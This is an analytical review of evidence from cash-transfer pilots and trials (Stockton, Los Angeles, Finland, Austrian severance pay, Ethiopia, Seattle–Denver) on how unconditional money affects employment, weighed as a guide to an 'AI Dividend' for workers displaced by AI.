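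University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) noted that the first papers did not cover long-term outcomes or benefits to children. A companion paper has since found limited effects on children, with more spending on them but no substantial improvement in their education. The researchers have permission to follow participants for many more years and may yet find later benefits, such as better careers or healthier families.

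Before publishing, the researchers asked other economists to predict the results. The 43 who answered the employment questions predicted fairly accurately how much less people would work, but they expected larger gains in hourly pay and education than the researchers found.

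## City pilots from Stockton to Los Angeles

Stockton, a city in California's Central Valley, paid 125 people $500 a month for two years from February 2019. After the first year, the city reported a large rise in full-time work among recipients, which attracted interest from other cities. Los Angeles followed in 2022 with a pilot that paid 3,202 people $1,000 a month for 12 months, the same amount and duration the AI Dividend first announced.

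Neither pilot settles whether cash changes how soon people find work. Stockton's gain in employment was not statistically significant, and the Los Angeles researchers lost touch with most of their control group. Across the 30 randomised American pilots with published employment results, the average effect is close to zero, but the four largest suggest that cash reduces employment by about three percentage points.

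### Stockton's rise in full-time work

Michael Tubbs, then mayor of Stockton, founded the Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) with money from donors, KQED reported. Its budget was $3 million, including $1 million from the Economic Security Project, according to the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, by the evaluators West and Castro (2023), reports that SEED posted invitations to 4,200 households in neighbourhoods where the median income was no higher than the city's, about $46,000 a year. A lottery among the 478 people who replied picked 131 to be offered the money, slightly more than the 125 usually reported, and 200 for a control group.

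Between February 2019 and February 2020, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40%, according to SEED. The control group's share rose from 32% to 37%. The university announced that recipients had found full-time work at more than twice the rate of non-recipients, presumably by comparing the 12-point rise with the five-point rise.

Recipients had started four points behind, so by the end of the year they were only three points ahead. If the recipient group happened to include more people who were briefly between jobs, some of its 12-point rise would have happened without the cash. The margin of error on the final gap would have been about 11 points even if everyone had answered the surveys.

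In their full 2023 analysis, West and Castro reported that the shift into employment was not statistically significant. They tested a different outcome, counting full-time workers, part-time workers and stay-at-home parents or caregivers as employed. On this measure, a recipient who left a job to look after a parent would show no change. The test covered just 46 recipients and 65 controls, so it neither confirms nor refutes the original claim about full-time work.

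Recipients' mental health improved in the first year. They averaged 18.4 on a distress scale from 10 to 50, compared with 21.4 for controls. They were also better able to cover a $400 emergency. The pandemic began a month after that survey, and in the second year neither difference was statistically significant. West and Castro also found no significant effect on employment that year or six months after the payments ended. By then, only about 55% of recipients and 35% of controls were still taking part. West and Castro suggest that $500 a month may have been too little to offset the pandemic, or that too few people remained to detect a difference.

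Recipients' monthly incomes were also steadier in the first year, varying by 19% on average compared with 26% for controls. The fixed payment itself may explain much of this difference. If someone's income swings by $500 around an average of $1,900, it varies by 26%. Adding a fixed $500 raises the average to $2,400 and cuts the variation to 21%, even if nothing else changes.

One recipient, Kent, said he got an internship only because the payments let him risk quitting a job first. A laid-off worker could similarly use the AI Dividend to accept an unpaid or badly paid start in a new field. But Stockton's trial was too small to show how many people did this, or how many used the money to put off looking for work.

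### Los Angeles pays $1,000 a month

The Los Angeles pilot, BIG:LEAP, drew more than 50,000 applications in ten days. Applicants had to have a dependent child or be pregnant, have an income at or below the federal poverty line, and have suffered medically or financially from the pandemic. A lottery assigned 3,202 people to receive the payments and 4,992 to a control group. The payments cost $38.4 million and nearly doubled the average recipient household's annual income of about $14,300. Kim, Castro and colleagues (2024) evaluated the pilot in *The American Guaranteed Income Studies* for a University of Pennsylvania research centre that Castro and West direct.

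A third of the participants, including about 1,050 recipients, were unemployed and looking for work when they applied. That is roughly 20 times as many recipients as the AI Dividend had enrolled by May. Kim and colleagues do not appear to report separate results for this group, but the figures for the whole sample show how the number of job seekers changed. Each pair in the table gives the figure for recipients first, then controls. The 12-month survey took place around the time of the last payments and the 18-month survey about six months later.

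| Share of participants | Before | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In paid work of any kind | 33% / 36% | 48% / 55% | 50% / 55% |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 33% / 33% | 19% / 10% | 18% / 10% |
| Stay-at-home parent or caregiver | 22% / 20% | 16% / 15% | 16% / 16% |
| Household could not afford the food it preferred | 50% / 49% | 45% / 52% | 52% / 55% |
| Could cover a $400 emergency | 10% / 10% | 15% / 7% | 15% / 7% |
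| Child in sports, lessons or clubs | 44% / 40% | 40% / 26% | 41% / 27% |
| Spent over 70% of income on housing | 57% / 57% | 48% / 43% | 49% / 36% |

Employment rose by 15 points among recipients and 19 among controls, an effect of minus four points. Yet Kim and colleagues write in their summary that, compared with controls, recipients were significantly more likely to get a full-time job than to be out of work and not looking for one. Both can be true because the summary compares only two of the survey's nine categories. At 12 months, 15% of recipients worked full time and 3% were unemployed and not looking, a ratio of five to one. Among controls the figures were 18% and 4%, a lower ratio of 4.5 to one even though a larger share worked full time.

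Kim and colleagues also observe that unemployed recipients were more likely than unemployed controls to be looking for work. This is encouraging because they had not given up, but nearly twice as many recipients as controls were still searching after a year. If the figures are right, the cash lengthened job searches, and it is not clear that recipients gained from the extra time. Six months after the payments ended, their household income was about $2,000 a year lower than the controls'.

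The clearest gains were in things money buys directly. After six months, 43% of recipients and 57% of controls said their household couldn't afford the food it preferred. The difference had halved by 12 months. Recipients were slightly less stressed than controls after six months. They were more distressed after 12 and 18 months, though Kim and colleagues consider that difference too small to matter clinically. Their report lists lower housing costs relative to income among the benefits, but controls improved more on this measure.

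Los Angeles officials had also asked whether cash would make people safer. More than half the participants who answered the question said a partner had abused them at some point. Within this group, the share reporting physical abuse in the past year fell from 29% to 23% among recipients over the first six months and rose from 30% to 33% among controls. Lici, a mother of two who had fled an abusive partner and was moving between shelters, used the money to buy food and rent a flat. Interviews like hers show how cash can help someone leave an abusive partner and stay away. However, recipients and controls had statistically different overall abuse scores only at 18 months, and up to 97% of answers to some questions were missing.

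Recipients also worried less than controls about crime in their neighbourhoods. Their worry hardly changed over the year, while the controls' average rose from 5.9 to 6.7 on a ten-point scale.

### The missing controls

After 12 months, 55% of the sample did not answer the survey. The rate was 30% among recipients and 71% among controls.

Kim and colleagues filled most of the gaps by multiple imputation. A computer predicts each missing answer from that person's known information and similar people's answers, then repeats the process with random variation to reflect the uncertainty. This works well if people who stop responding resemble those who stay, once the analyst has accounted for what the earlier surveys recorded, but it can't correct for differences the surveys missed. For example, if controls stopped answering because they had found jobs and were busy, the imputed figures would understate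 how many controls were working.

The comparison at 12 months therefore depends heavily on predictions about the seven in ten controls who didn't answer. If 55% of the controls who answered had jobs, for example, the true share for the whole control group could be anywhere from 16%, with none of the missing people working, to 87%, with all of them working. Neither extreme is plausible, but a much smaller error in the predictions could erase a four-point effect or double it.

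The abuse results are another reason for caution. For these, the researchers published both raw and imputed figures. In the imputed figures, the share of controls reporting physical abuse rose from 30% to 58% in six months, and the recipients' share rose almost as much. The raw figures show no similar rise. Kim and colleagues argue that imputation can correct for victims' reluctance to answer, but such a sudden rise in both groups looks more like a product of the method.

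The gains in food are believable because one would expect them when a very poor family's income nearly doubles, and Long Beach's first phase had a similar result. The employment result is also consistent with stronger evidence from elsewhere. But BIG:LEAP alone can't establish either result, even though it had 25 times as many recipients as Stockton.

### Thirty trials, from −18.9 to +20.0

Corinth and Mayhew tried to assess the whole record. They work at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, but they list each trial's estimate, so anyone can check their averages. They counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid about $481 million to 40,921 people. Only 52 had published results for individuals, and 30 of those were randomised trials that reported employment.

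The average effect on employment in these 30 trials was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, and the median was a fall of half a point. The effect was positive in 13 trials, negative in 15 and zero in two. The estimates ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20.0 points in Denver.

Most trials this small would produce very different estimates even if they all ran the same programme, so Denver's better result may not mean that its programme was better than Montgomery County's. Half of the trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average 37% of participants were missing from the results, so a typical trial compared roughly 95 recipients with 110 controls. If the lottery puts five extra people who were about to find work anyway into the recipient group, employment there rises by about five points.

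Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The table is based on the assumptions that about half of each group is working and that the cash reduces employment by three points.

| People who answer in each group | Margin of error | Chance that the trial reports a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | 34% |
| 400 | ±7 points | 20% |
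| 1,600 | ±3.5 points | 4% |

So if 30 cities each ran a trial of the smallest size, about ten would wrongly report that the cash had increased employment, even if they had all run their lotteries properly and described their data honestly. A reader who saw only one of those ten reports couldn't tell that its finding was wrong.

Chance alone would give the estimates from typical small trials a standard deviation of about seven points. The standard deviation across the 30 trials is 8.4, so real differences between the programmes need not explain much of the variation. The estimates for Denver and Montgomery County are somewhat more extreme than chance would usually produce in 30 trials, so something else may have contributed, such as who enrolled or who dropped out.

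Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Seventy of the 122 pilots had published no results for individuals, and cities may be more willing to publish good results than bad ones.

### How much weight should the four largest carry?

Four of the 30 trials paid at least 500 people each, and together they account for 55% of all recipients. They are BIG:LEAP (−4 points), Compton (−5), the OpenResearch study (−4.1) and Chelsea Eats (+0.2), which gave 1,067 people in Chelsea, Massachusetts, $2,700 each over nine months from September 2020. The average change across the four was −3.2 points.

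Corinth and Mayhew point out that this agrees with other research on income and work. In the four large pilots, a 10% rise in household income lowered employment by 1.8% on average. They cite a study of the expanded Child Tax Credit of 2021, which found that the same rise in income lowered employment by 3.4%. The study used tax records to compare parents of children just under six, who received more money, with parents of children just over six.

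However, the average of the four trials depends on the size cutoff. Lowering it from 500 recipients to 400 would add Denver, Newark and Baby's First Years and change the average from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 0.9. Weighting all 30 trials by their number of recipients gives a fall of 0.4.

A large trial can still be unreliable if many participants drop out. Compton and BIG:LEAP each lost around half their sample. OpenResearch's study was large and kept nearly all its participants, so it provides most of the evidence for a modest fall in employment. The other trials do little to contradict that finding, because most of them could not have detected an effect of four percentage points.

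Corinth and Mayhew are cautious about applying the trial results to AI. All the trials ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it, when jobs, prices and government benefits were unusual. They write that even trials from normal times might not predict how people would behave once AI had transformed the labour market.

### Is employment the right test?

Supporters of guaranteed income had interpreted the same record differently. In May 2025, Mayors for a Guaranteed Income issued a press release headlined "Twenty Guaranteed Income Studies Show Increased Employment", followed by a list of other benefits. If the headline means that all 20 studies found an increase, it is hard to reconcile with the review, which found increases in only 13 trials, including a 0.2-point increase in Chelsea.

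These pilots had aims besides employment. Kim and colleagues set out to study quality of life, people's sense of their own worth, and income, and they object to a public debate that ties human dignity to economic output. They stress that looking after children and elderly relatives is also work, though unpaid. Some of the parents they interviewed had taken lower-paid jobs with predictable hours or a shorter commute so that they could put their children to bed. Employment rates would not reflect that improvement, and earnings data would show only the lower pay.

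This is a fair criticism of judging a programme for poor parents by employment alone, but it does not explain the Los Angeles figures. After 12 months, recipients were only one percentage point more likely than controls to be at home caring for someone, but nine points more likely to be looking for a job. The Stockton analysis counted care as employment, but valuing care does not require this. Reporting care and employment separately lets readers see how much paid work people gave up and what they did with the time.

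West and Castro call the lack of a significant difference in employment particularly important, because many people expect recipients of free money to stop working. Stockton's data are evidence that recipients did not quit work in large numbers, but they don't clearly rule out a fall in employment of about four percentage points, like the one OpenResearch found.

Employment is harder to disregard for workers displaced by AI. Salazar says the AI Dividend is meant to help people find another job, and its recipients joined because they had lost work they wanted.

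### The Bay Area pilots

In October 2026, a New York Times report brought guaranteed income back into the debate about AI. Its reporters had spent a year following people in San Francisco Bay Area pilots that paid about $1,300 a month and received funding from Google. One of the reporters, Eli Tan, discussed the story in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). He said AI leaders were proposing a basic income to help people through large disruptions to the job market, and that he wanted to show readers how complicated life on assistance is.

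The recipient he described in most detail, Ms Weeks, lived in Santa Cruz with her 14-month-old son. Two months into the programme her grandfather died, and her mother and sister, who had been living with him, moved in with her. She supported all of them while attending community college. Other families used the money for a birthday party at an amusement park, or a dinner out where they could order anything on the menu. Tan said these things made "all the difference" to people but would not appear in economic data.

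That is a reasonable point about what surveys miss, and Ms Weeks's year shows how quickly a payment meant for one household can end up supporting two. The account is much less useful as a guide to AI job loss, because Marketplace does not report the number of recipients, the eligibility rules or any measured effect on work, and it does not describe anyone who had lost a job to AI. The technology leaders who favour such payments make the link to AI, while the evidence that the payments help comes from the recipients and from Tan's observations of them.

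A separate pilot in the Bay Area city of Alameda did measure its effects, using a control group of 180. The city paid 150 low-income residents $1,000 a month for two years from December 2023. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) reports that 35% of recipients had more than $500 in savings at the end, compared with 12% of controls. Recipients were also less distressed and less likely to have gone into debt (16% compared with 27%).

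The evaluators found no significant difference in whether people worked, counting unpaid work, or in how many hours they worked. Recipients were less likely than controls to work full time and more likely to work part time, which the evaluators interpret as a move to more flexible jobs. An income effect could equally explain the shift, since recipients worked 2.4 fewer hours a week at the end, though that difference may be due to chance. Using the interim results, Corinth and Mayhew had estimated that the payments reduced employment by seven percentage points. In a trial this small, a reduction of that size could easily be statistically insignificant, so the two findings may be consistent.

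Alameda's comparison has another weakness. The lottery selected 192 people to receive payments, but 42 never did, because staff couldn't reach them, found them ineligible or heard that they didn't want to take part. Abt Global, the research firm that evaluated the pilot for the City of Alameda, treated these people as if they had not answered the surveys and used statistical adjustments to compensate. Similar people remained in the control group, so if many of the 42 had found jobs, the cash's effect on employment could look worse than it was.

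## Unconditional money for people out of work: Finland's trial and severance pay

In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, who kept the money if they found work. For most of them it replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, so they had little more to live on until they got a job. Severance pay, by contrast, gives people more to live on after they lose a job but doesn't change how much they would gain by taking a new one.

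The AI Dividend resembles severance pay more than the Finnish trial, provided the stipend continues when a recipient starts work. In Austria, a severance payment of two months' wages slowed recipients' return to work by about a tenth and did little or nothing to improve their next job. But in a recent trial in Ethiopia, extra money for laid-off workers lastingly reduced employment when they got it all at once but not when they got it monthly.

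### A benefit that people could keep

Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, picked the 2,000 by lottery from about 175,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were on minimum unemployment benefits in November 2016. The rest formed the control group. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) uses data from official registers of jobs and benefits. Because participation was compulsory by law and the registers don't rely on survey responses, the employment results avoid the missing data that weakened the Compton and Los Angeles studies.

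The old benefit was €697 a month before tax, or roughly €560 after. Someone in the control group who found a job lost 50 cents of the benefit for each euro earned above €300 a month, paid tax on the wage and often lost some housing benefit too. Recipients paid the same taxes but kept the whole €560. The table shows how much of a new wage each group would have kept on average, after tax and lost benefits.

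| Monthly wage in the new job | Kept by a control | Kept by a recipient | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €469 | €587 | +€118 |
| €2,000 | €690 | €1,150 | +€460 |

A full-time cleaner or hairdresser in Finland typically earned about €2,000. The basic income raised the financial gain from taking such a job by two-thirds.

Recipients also no longer had to look for work or attend programmes to get their money, which could have reduced employment. But many were not fully freed from these conditions. For 42% of recipients, a supplement for children had made their old benefits larger than €560, and they could claim the difference only if they registered as jobseekers and followed the usual rules.

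The government had wanted to include people with jobs, which would have shown whether a basic income leads workers to cut their hours. It dropped the idea mainly because the tax authority said there was too little time to change the tax rules. Kela's *Basic income experiment* reports that the planners recommended a larger trial in 2018 that would include other people on low incomes. But the trial ended that December with its original 2,000 recipients.

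### Days in work

Verho and colleagues' main results are below, with 95% ranges in brackets. The ranges for earnings and programmes come from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Controls, 2017 | Effect, 2017 | Controls, 2018 | Effect, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in work | 49.1 | +1.5 (−2.3 to +5.4) | 77.3 | +6.6 (+1.3 to +11.9) |
| Earnings | €4,251 | +€9 (−€276 to +€294) | €6,715 | +€295 (−€117 to +€707) |
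| Days in training and work programmes | 109.5 | −12.5 (−17.9 to −7.1) | 96.4 | −15.9 (−21.2 to −10.6) |

In the first year, the basic income had no clear effect on work. The range runs from a 5% fall in days worked to an 11% rise, so a modest effect in either direction is possible, but not a large rise. In the 1990s, a Canadian trial paid long-term welfare recipients, mostly single mothers, a generous supplement if they took full-time work. Verho and colleagues calculate that if the Finns had responded as strongly to their own improved incentives to work, their employment would have risen by about 25%.

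The second-year results look better, but a benefit reform makes them hard to interpret. From January 2018, the "activation model" cut claimants' benefits by 4.65% for three months if they had not worked at least 18 hours or spent five days in a programme during the previous three months. Someone in the control group on the basic benefit would lose about €32 a month. Recipients could lose only a small part of any top-up they claimed, because the reform did not reduce the €560 payment.

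The reform could have hidden part of the basic income's effect by pushing controls into work, or exaggerated it by pushing them into programmes that left less time for job hunting. The programmes probably explain little of the measured effect, because the gap in programme days widened by only about three days. Verho and colleagues also suggest that publicity about the reform may have drawn attention to small jobs, which paid recipients better than controls. The basic income may also have needed more than a year to have an effect.

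Kela led the official evaluation, Kangas, Jauhiainen and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (2020), with universities and research institutes. Its headline employment figure covers November 2017 to October 2018, and ten of those 12 months came after the reform. *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, reports that recipients worked 78 days on average in that period, six more than controls. It also reports that employment improved among families with children in both years, but that results for small groups are uncertain. Verho and colleagues found no statistically significant first-year effect in any group. Oddly, their estimates for different family types were smaller where the incentive to work had improved more.

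### Why did better incentives do so little?

Many recipients had problems that a larger reward for work doesn't solve. About a third had only a basic education, a quarter spoke a foreign language at home or as their mother tongue, and 16% had a medical condition that made work harder to find. They had worked an average of 24 days in 2016. Recipients also gained the full €560 only if they earned at least €1,700 a month, which many of them may not have been able to do.

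Most Finns who had recently lost a steady job were not in the trial. Those who belonged to an unemployment fund received an earnings-related benefit averaging €1,371 a month. The results therefore apply better to AI Dividend recipients who have been out of work for a long time than to those laid off recently. Even for the long-term unemployed, the comparison is rough, because an unemployed coding graduate needs different help from a Finn with a long-term illness.

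Recipients mostly kept using employment services even though they were now free to stop. Two-thirds agreed an employment plan with a caseworker in the first year, and recipients overall spent only 11% fewer days in programmes than the control group. According to the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results*, the research group concluded that most recipients had no problem with the conditions attached to these services.

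Verho and colleagues attribute the attendance to money. Programme participants got supplements and expenses that raised their benefits by 13.7% on average, so they still gained financially by attending. The Finnish result is relevant to the AI Dividend's mentoring and group projects, which also appear to be voluntary. It shows that people will attend without a threat to their income, but perhaps only if someone pays them extra.

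This also makes it less likely that better incentives raised employment a lot while the lack of conditions lowered it by about as much. If recipients hardly used their new freedom, that freedom can't have reduced employment much.

### The well-being survey

In a phone survey near the end of the trial, recipients reported being more satisfied with their lives than controls, less depressed and lonely, and more financially secure. They also reported more trust in other people and in institutions. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of controls answered the survey. If contented recipients were especially willing to talk to the agency that paid them, the results would exaggerate the benefit. Nobody had surveyed the two groups at the start, so the researchers couldn't check whether the recipients and controls who answered had been alike before the trial.

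Minna Ylikännö, who led Kela's research team, said the study could not establish with certainty that the basic income caused the difference. If it did, the benefit would have come largely from knowing that the payment was secure, or from not having to justify it, because most recipients had little extra money while they were out of work. American pilots can't separate those effects from the effect of being richer.

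The researchers also interviewed 81 recipients. Some had taken up voluntary work or looked after relatives, and many felt more in control of their lives. Others felt under pressure to find a job because they were in the experiment. Helena Blomberg-Kroll, a professor at the University of Helsinki, concluded that the money seemed to make already active people more active but did not solve the problems of those in difficult situations.

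### Austria's three-year rule

Workers who get severance pay have usually been in their jobs longer than workers who get none, and may have worked for better companies, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of the money. Austrian law allowed a better comparison. Until a reform in 2003, most private-sector workers who were laid off got two months' salary if they had been in the job for at least three years, and nothing otherwise.

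Someone laid off after 37 months in a job gets the lump sum, but is otherwise probably much like someone laid off after 35 months, who doesn't. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007), in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, used this threshold to study more than half a million job losers, a method called regression discontinuity design. Time to the next job should change smoothly with time in the old one, so a sudden jump at exactly three years is probably due to the severance pay.

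They found that the lump sum reduced the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12%. For example, if 20% of those still searching would otherwise find a job each month, a 10% reduction lowers that to 18%. After six months, 70% would have found work instead of 74%.

Card and colleagues found that the slower search had little or no effect on how much the next job paid or how long it lasted. In the later OpenResearch study, recipients also spent longer out of work without getting better jobs.

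The comparison would fail if employers fired people just before the three-year mark to avoid paying. Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer (2026), in *Mitigating Mobility Frictions*, found that an unusual number of jobs ended in the last month before it. But they found similar spikes just before two and four years, when nobody was about to qualify for a first severance payment. The spikes disappeared when they removed jobs that had lasted an exact number of years, which suggests that these were fixed-term contracts running out. Workers just above the threshold also earned about 3% more than those just below it, but adjusting for this small difference hardly changed their own results.

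### Two reasons to search for longer

Economists have long known that higher unemployment benefits lead to longer unemployment. They usually attributed this to moral hazard, meaning that benefits reward people for staying out of work. In *Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (2008), Chetty argued that much of the effect occurs because benefits let people with no savings wait, rather than take the first job available to pay the rent. He calls this the liquidity effect.

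In his model, people search harder the larger the gap between how well off they would be with a job and without one. Suppose an extra dollar is worth ten points of well-being to a woman while she is unemployed and short of money, but only four once she has a wage. A dollar of unemployment benefit comes only if she stays out of work, so it narrows the gap by ten points. A dollar that she keeps either way adds ten points without a job and four with one, so it narrows the gap by six. The other four points are moral hazard, and a one-dollar cut in the wage she could earn would have the same effect. Chetty writes this as

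∂s/∂b = ∂s/∂A − ∂s/∂w

where s is how hard she searches, b is the benefit, A is cash she keeps whatever happens and w is the wage. The term for cash is the liquidity effect. It is zero for someone with ample savings, who can spend about the same in and out of work and to whom an extra dollar is therefore worth the same in both.

This differs from the ordinary income effect. A few thousand dollars is tiny compared with a lifetime's earnings, so it should hardly change how much someone works over their career. It matters much more to someone who can't borrow and has rent due soon.

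Chetty estimated that liquidity accounts for about 60% of the effect of American unemployment benefits on how long people stay unemployed, the same share as in the invented numbers above. A 10% rise in benefits lengthened unemployment by 7% to 10% among groups likely to be short of cash, but had a much smaller effect among people better able to cope financially. Severance pay, worth about $4,000 on average, lengthened unemployment among people with few assets but not among others. Nearly half of Americans who lost a job reported having no liquid wealth.

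The American severance evidence is weaker than the Austrian evidence because no threshold separated similar workers. Chetty adjusted for age, income, industry and time in the job, among other things, and found that workers who received larger payments stayed unemployed longer. He acknowledges that this evidence is not conclusive.

If people stay unemployed because taking a job would end their benefit, taxpayers are paying for a choice that the benefit distorted. But people who search longer because they can finally afford to are doing what richer people already do, and Chetty infers that the extra time is worth something to them, even if their next job pays no more. That inference is reasonable if people judge their own interests well, but weaker if they underestimate how much harder it gets to find a job after a year away. Such a mistake could matter for workers whose skills AI is making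 obsolete.

### Newer evidence from Norway, Austria and Ethiopia

If the liquidity explanation is right, severance pay should matter less in a country where few people are short of cash. Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2011), in *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search*, tested this in Norway, which has unusually equal wealth and generous unemployment benefits. They used age thresholds and changes over time in the severance rules, and interpreted their results as evidence that laid-off workers were short of cash even there. According to the International Growth Centre, laid-off workers' spending in Brazil depends heavily on the cash they have on hand, so the timing of payments matters.

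Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer used the Austrian rule to study whether severance pay helps people take jobs farther away. Among people who found new work, those just above the three-year threshold took jobs 5.7 kilometres farther from their old employer, an increase of about 10%. The increase was about 20% for workers with below-average wages and 6% for the rest. The effect was also somewhat larger in regions with high unemployment.

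So the lump sum changed which jobs people took, even though Card and colleagues found no gain in pay. A more distant job isn't necessarily better, since it may just mean a longer commute, but it could help someone whose local employers have stopped hiring. If AI has reduced demand for programmers everywhere, being able to take a job further away would help a programmer less than a call centre worker whose town has lost its main employer.

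The Ethiopian trial is the most direct challenge to the liquidity explanation. In *Mitigating the Consequences of Job Loss in Lower-Income Countries*, Hensel, Abebe and colleagues (2026) followed 1,410 women who lost their jobs at a clothing factory in 2022, after the United States withdrew Ethiopia's tariff exemption. All were due severance pay of two or three months' wages. A lottery gave 488 of them a further 810 birr a month, about 60% of a typical wage, for five months, whether or not they found work. Another 451 got a lump sum of the same value after expected inflation, and the rest got nothing extra.

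Fourteen months after the layoffs, the lump sum had reduced factory employment by 11 percentage points and increased the share of women who had left the city by 8 points. The monthly payments had no lasting effect on either. They also did more to protect living standards, offsetting about 40% of the fall in spending after the job loss. Women who got the lump sum spent much more at first, but the difference soon shrank.

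In Chetty's model, a lump sum and a series of unconditional payments should affect job search similarly. Hensel and colleagues therefore doubt that liquidity explains why lump sums reduce employment. Before announcing the assignments, they had asked the women in the two paid groups which form of payment they wanted. A quarter strongly preferred monthly payments, mainly to control their spending. The fall in employment came from the other three-quarters. Some of them seem to have used the lump sum to give up factory work, often by moving back home, and they were more likely to have married and had children by the end.

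This is compatible with the Austrian finding about distance, because a lump sum can pay for a move that monthly instalments can't, and where people move depends on what is there. Austrians took jobs farther away, while many of the Ethiopian women returned to small towns and villages with little factory work. But most of the women were unmarried migrants in their early twenties, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to middle-aged Americans with mortgages.

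### What the results predict for $1,000 a month

An American who used to earn $4,000 a month might now get $400 a week in unemployment insurance, or about $1,730 a month. Before tax, a new job at $3,500 a month would leave her about $1,770 a month better off, whether or not she also had a $1,000 stipend that she kept after starting work. Her unemployment insurance still penalizes her for taking a job, and the stipend doesn't change that penalty.

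The Austrian lump sum would be worth $8,000 to her, the same as eight months of the stipend. If she responded as the Austrians did, she would take somewhat longer to find a job, and it would pay about as much as the one she would have found otherwise. Chetty's results suggest that an engineer with a large severance package would hardly change her search, while someone with no savings would slow down.

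The Ethiopian result implies that neither would slow down much, because the money comes monthly. That study deserves weight because it is the only one of these that randomly assigned monthly cash to people who had just lost their jobs, but its payments lasted only five months. OpenResearch's monthly payments did reduce employment over three years, though most of its participants had jobs at the start, and in Compton it made little difference whether families were paid twice a month or quarterly. Monthly payment may reduce the risk of a longer search, but one trial isn't enough to rule that risk out.

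After her unemployment insurance runs out, the stipend might be her only income. An extra dollar is worth most to her then, so Chetty's model implies a strong liquidity effect. But $1,000 a month won't cover rent and food in most American cities, so she would still be under heavy pressure to find work. The Austrian study is less help here because its job losers could generally claim unemployment benefits as well. The Finnish trial didn't test this situation either, since it gave people a better reward for working instead of more money while they searched.

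Finland is more relevant to whether the AI Dividend should stop paying people who find a job. The organisers' phrase "up to $1,000" leaves that possibility open. The Finnish trial replaced a benefit that shrank with earnings, which removed much of what Chetty calls moral hazard. His estimates imply that this should have led people back to work sooner, as the Canadian supplement did, but it made little difference in the first year. Incentives may matter less to people whom few employers want to hire. If so, ending the stipend when someone starts work might do little harm among the long-term unemployed, but it would be riskier for recently laid-off workers who have job offers to consider.

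## Cash combined with retraining for displaced workers

Cash alone has seldom led people to retrain, although the AI Dividend's organisers say it gives them time to do so. In the OpenResearch trial, $1,000 a month for three years hardly changed how many people studied or trained. The AI Dividend combines cash with mentoring and projects. American governments have tried similar combinations since the 1970s, with mixed results.

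In Seattle and Denver, subsidised training led people to study more but not to earn more, whether or not they also got cash. Workers who lost their jobs to imports seem to have gained slowly from training paired with income support, and the gain eventually faded. Training designed with employers for particular jobs and wage insurance have both done better.

### The Seattle–Denver experiment

From 1968, the federal government ran four trials of a negative income tax, mainly to find out how much a guaranteed income would reduce work. The largest began in 1970 and enrolled 4,800 low- and middle-income families in Seattle and Denver. It was the only one to test whether counselling and training could limit the fall in work, as Hall (1980) notes in *The Counseling and Training Subsidy Treatments*.

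A lottery decided who got cash, counselling, both or neither. Greenberg and Shroder (1991), in *Digest of the Social Experiments*, give the number of families in each group:

| | No counselling | Counselling, with or without a training subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| No cash | 1,041 | 1,012 |
| Negative income tax | 946 | 1,801 |

This is the right design for testing the AI Dividend's premise. If cash makes training more useful, training should help families who got cash more than those who did not.

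The cash plans guaranteed families an income of between 95% and 140% of the poverty line for three or five years, and cut payments by 50 to 80 cents for each dollar they earned. Community college staff provided "nondirective" counselling, helping people work out what they wanted to do without steering them towards particular jobs. Some families got only counselling, while others also had half or all of their tuition paid for job training or for a course at any institution they chose.

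The cash reduced how much people worked. In the second year, husbands worked 9% fewer hours than those in the control group, wives 21% fewer and single mothers 14% fewer. As in the OpenResearch trial, most of the fall came from longer spells without a job rather than shorter working weeks. Some of the measured fall was not real, because families under-reported their earnings to get larger payments. Munnell discusses this problem in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, an overview of a 1986 conference.

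Training subsidies that covered full tuition raised average schooling by 0.11 to 0.27 years, counting people who never enrolled. Subsidies that covered half had a significant effect only on single mothers, and counselling alone had no significant effect.

People in the training programmes earned less in the first year, as the researchers expected, since some were in class. Unexpectedly, their earnings did not recover. In later years, every significant effect the researchers found on husbands' or wives' earnings was negative, even after the experiment had ended. Single mothers tended to earn more with counselling alone and less with a subsidy, though these differences were often not significant. Training seemed to have about the same effect with and without the negative income tax, so there is no sign that cash helped people get more out of their courses.

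Some of the people who most resemble AI Dividend recipients had the worst results. Among husbands who had been unemployed or very poor before the experiment, those offered only counselling earned $1,600 to $1,700 less than their counterparts in the year after the five-year programme ended. That was a large gap, since a family with one earner had to make less than $9,000 a year to qualify.

The researchers thought that nondirective counselling had encouraged some people to start overambitious academic courses that they did not finish or could not use in the job market. This is plausible for people who got tuition subsidies, but less convincing for the husbands who got only counselling, because counselling alone did not significantly increase schooling. Counselling may have led these husbands to turn down ordinary jobs while they looked for something better, but nobody interviewed the participants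 or counsellors to find out.

Greenberg and Shroder mention another explanation. Other studies from the 1970s also found that extra schooling did little for people's pay, so the same courses might have raised earnings more in another decade. They also point out that the experiment had 48 treatment groups, which wasted much of the benefit of its size, so some of the results for smaller groups may be due to chance.

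The cash had a better effect on education among teenagers, at least in some places. In the New Jersey trial, teenagers in families on moderately generous plans were 25% to 50% more likely to finish high school. Munnell reports that across the four experiments, extra schooling almost completely offset the fall in young people's work. Greenberg and Shroder found no such increase in Seattle and Denver. Even if Munnell is right overall, the result may not apply to displaced workers, because staying in school at 17 is much easier than returning to it at 45.

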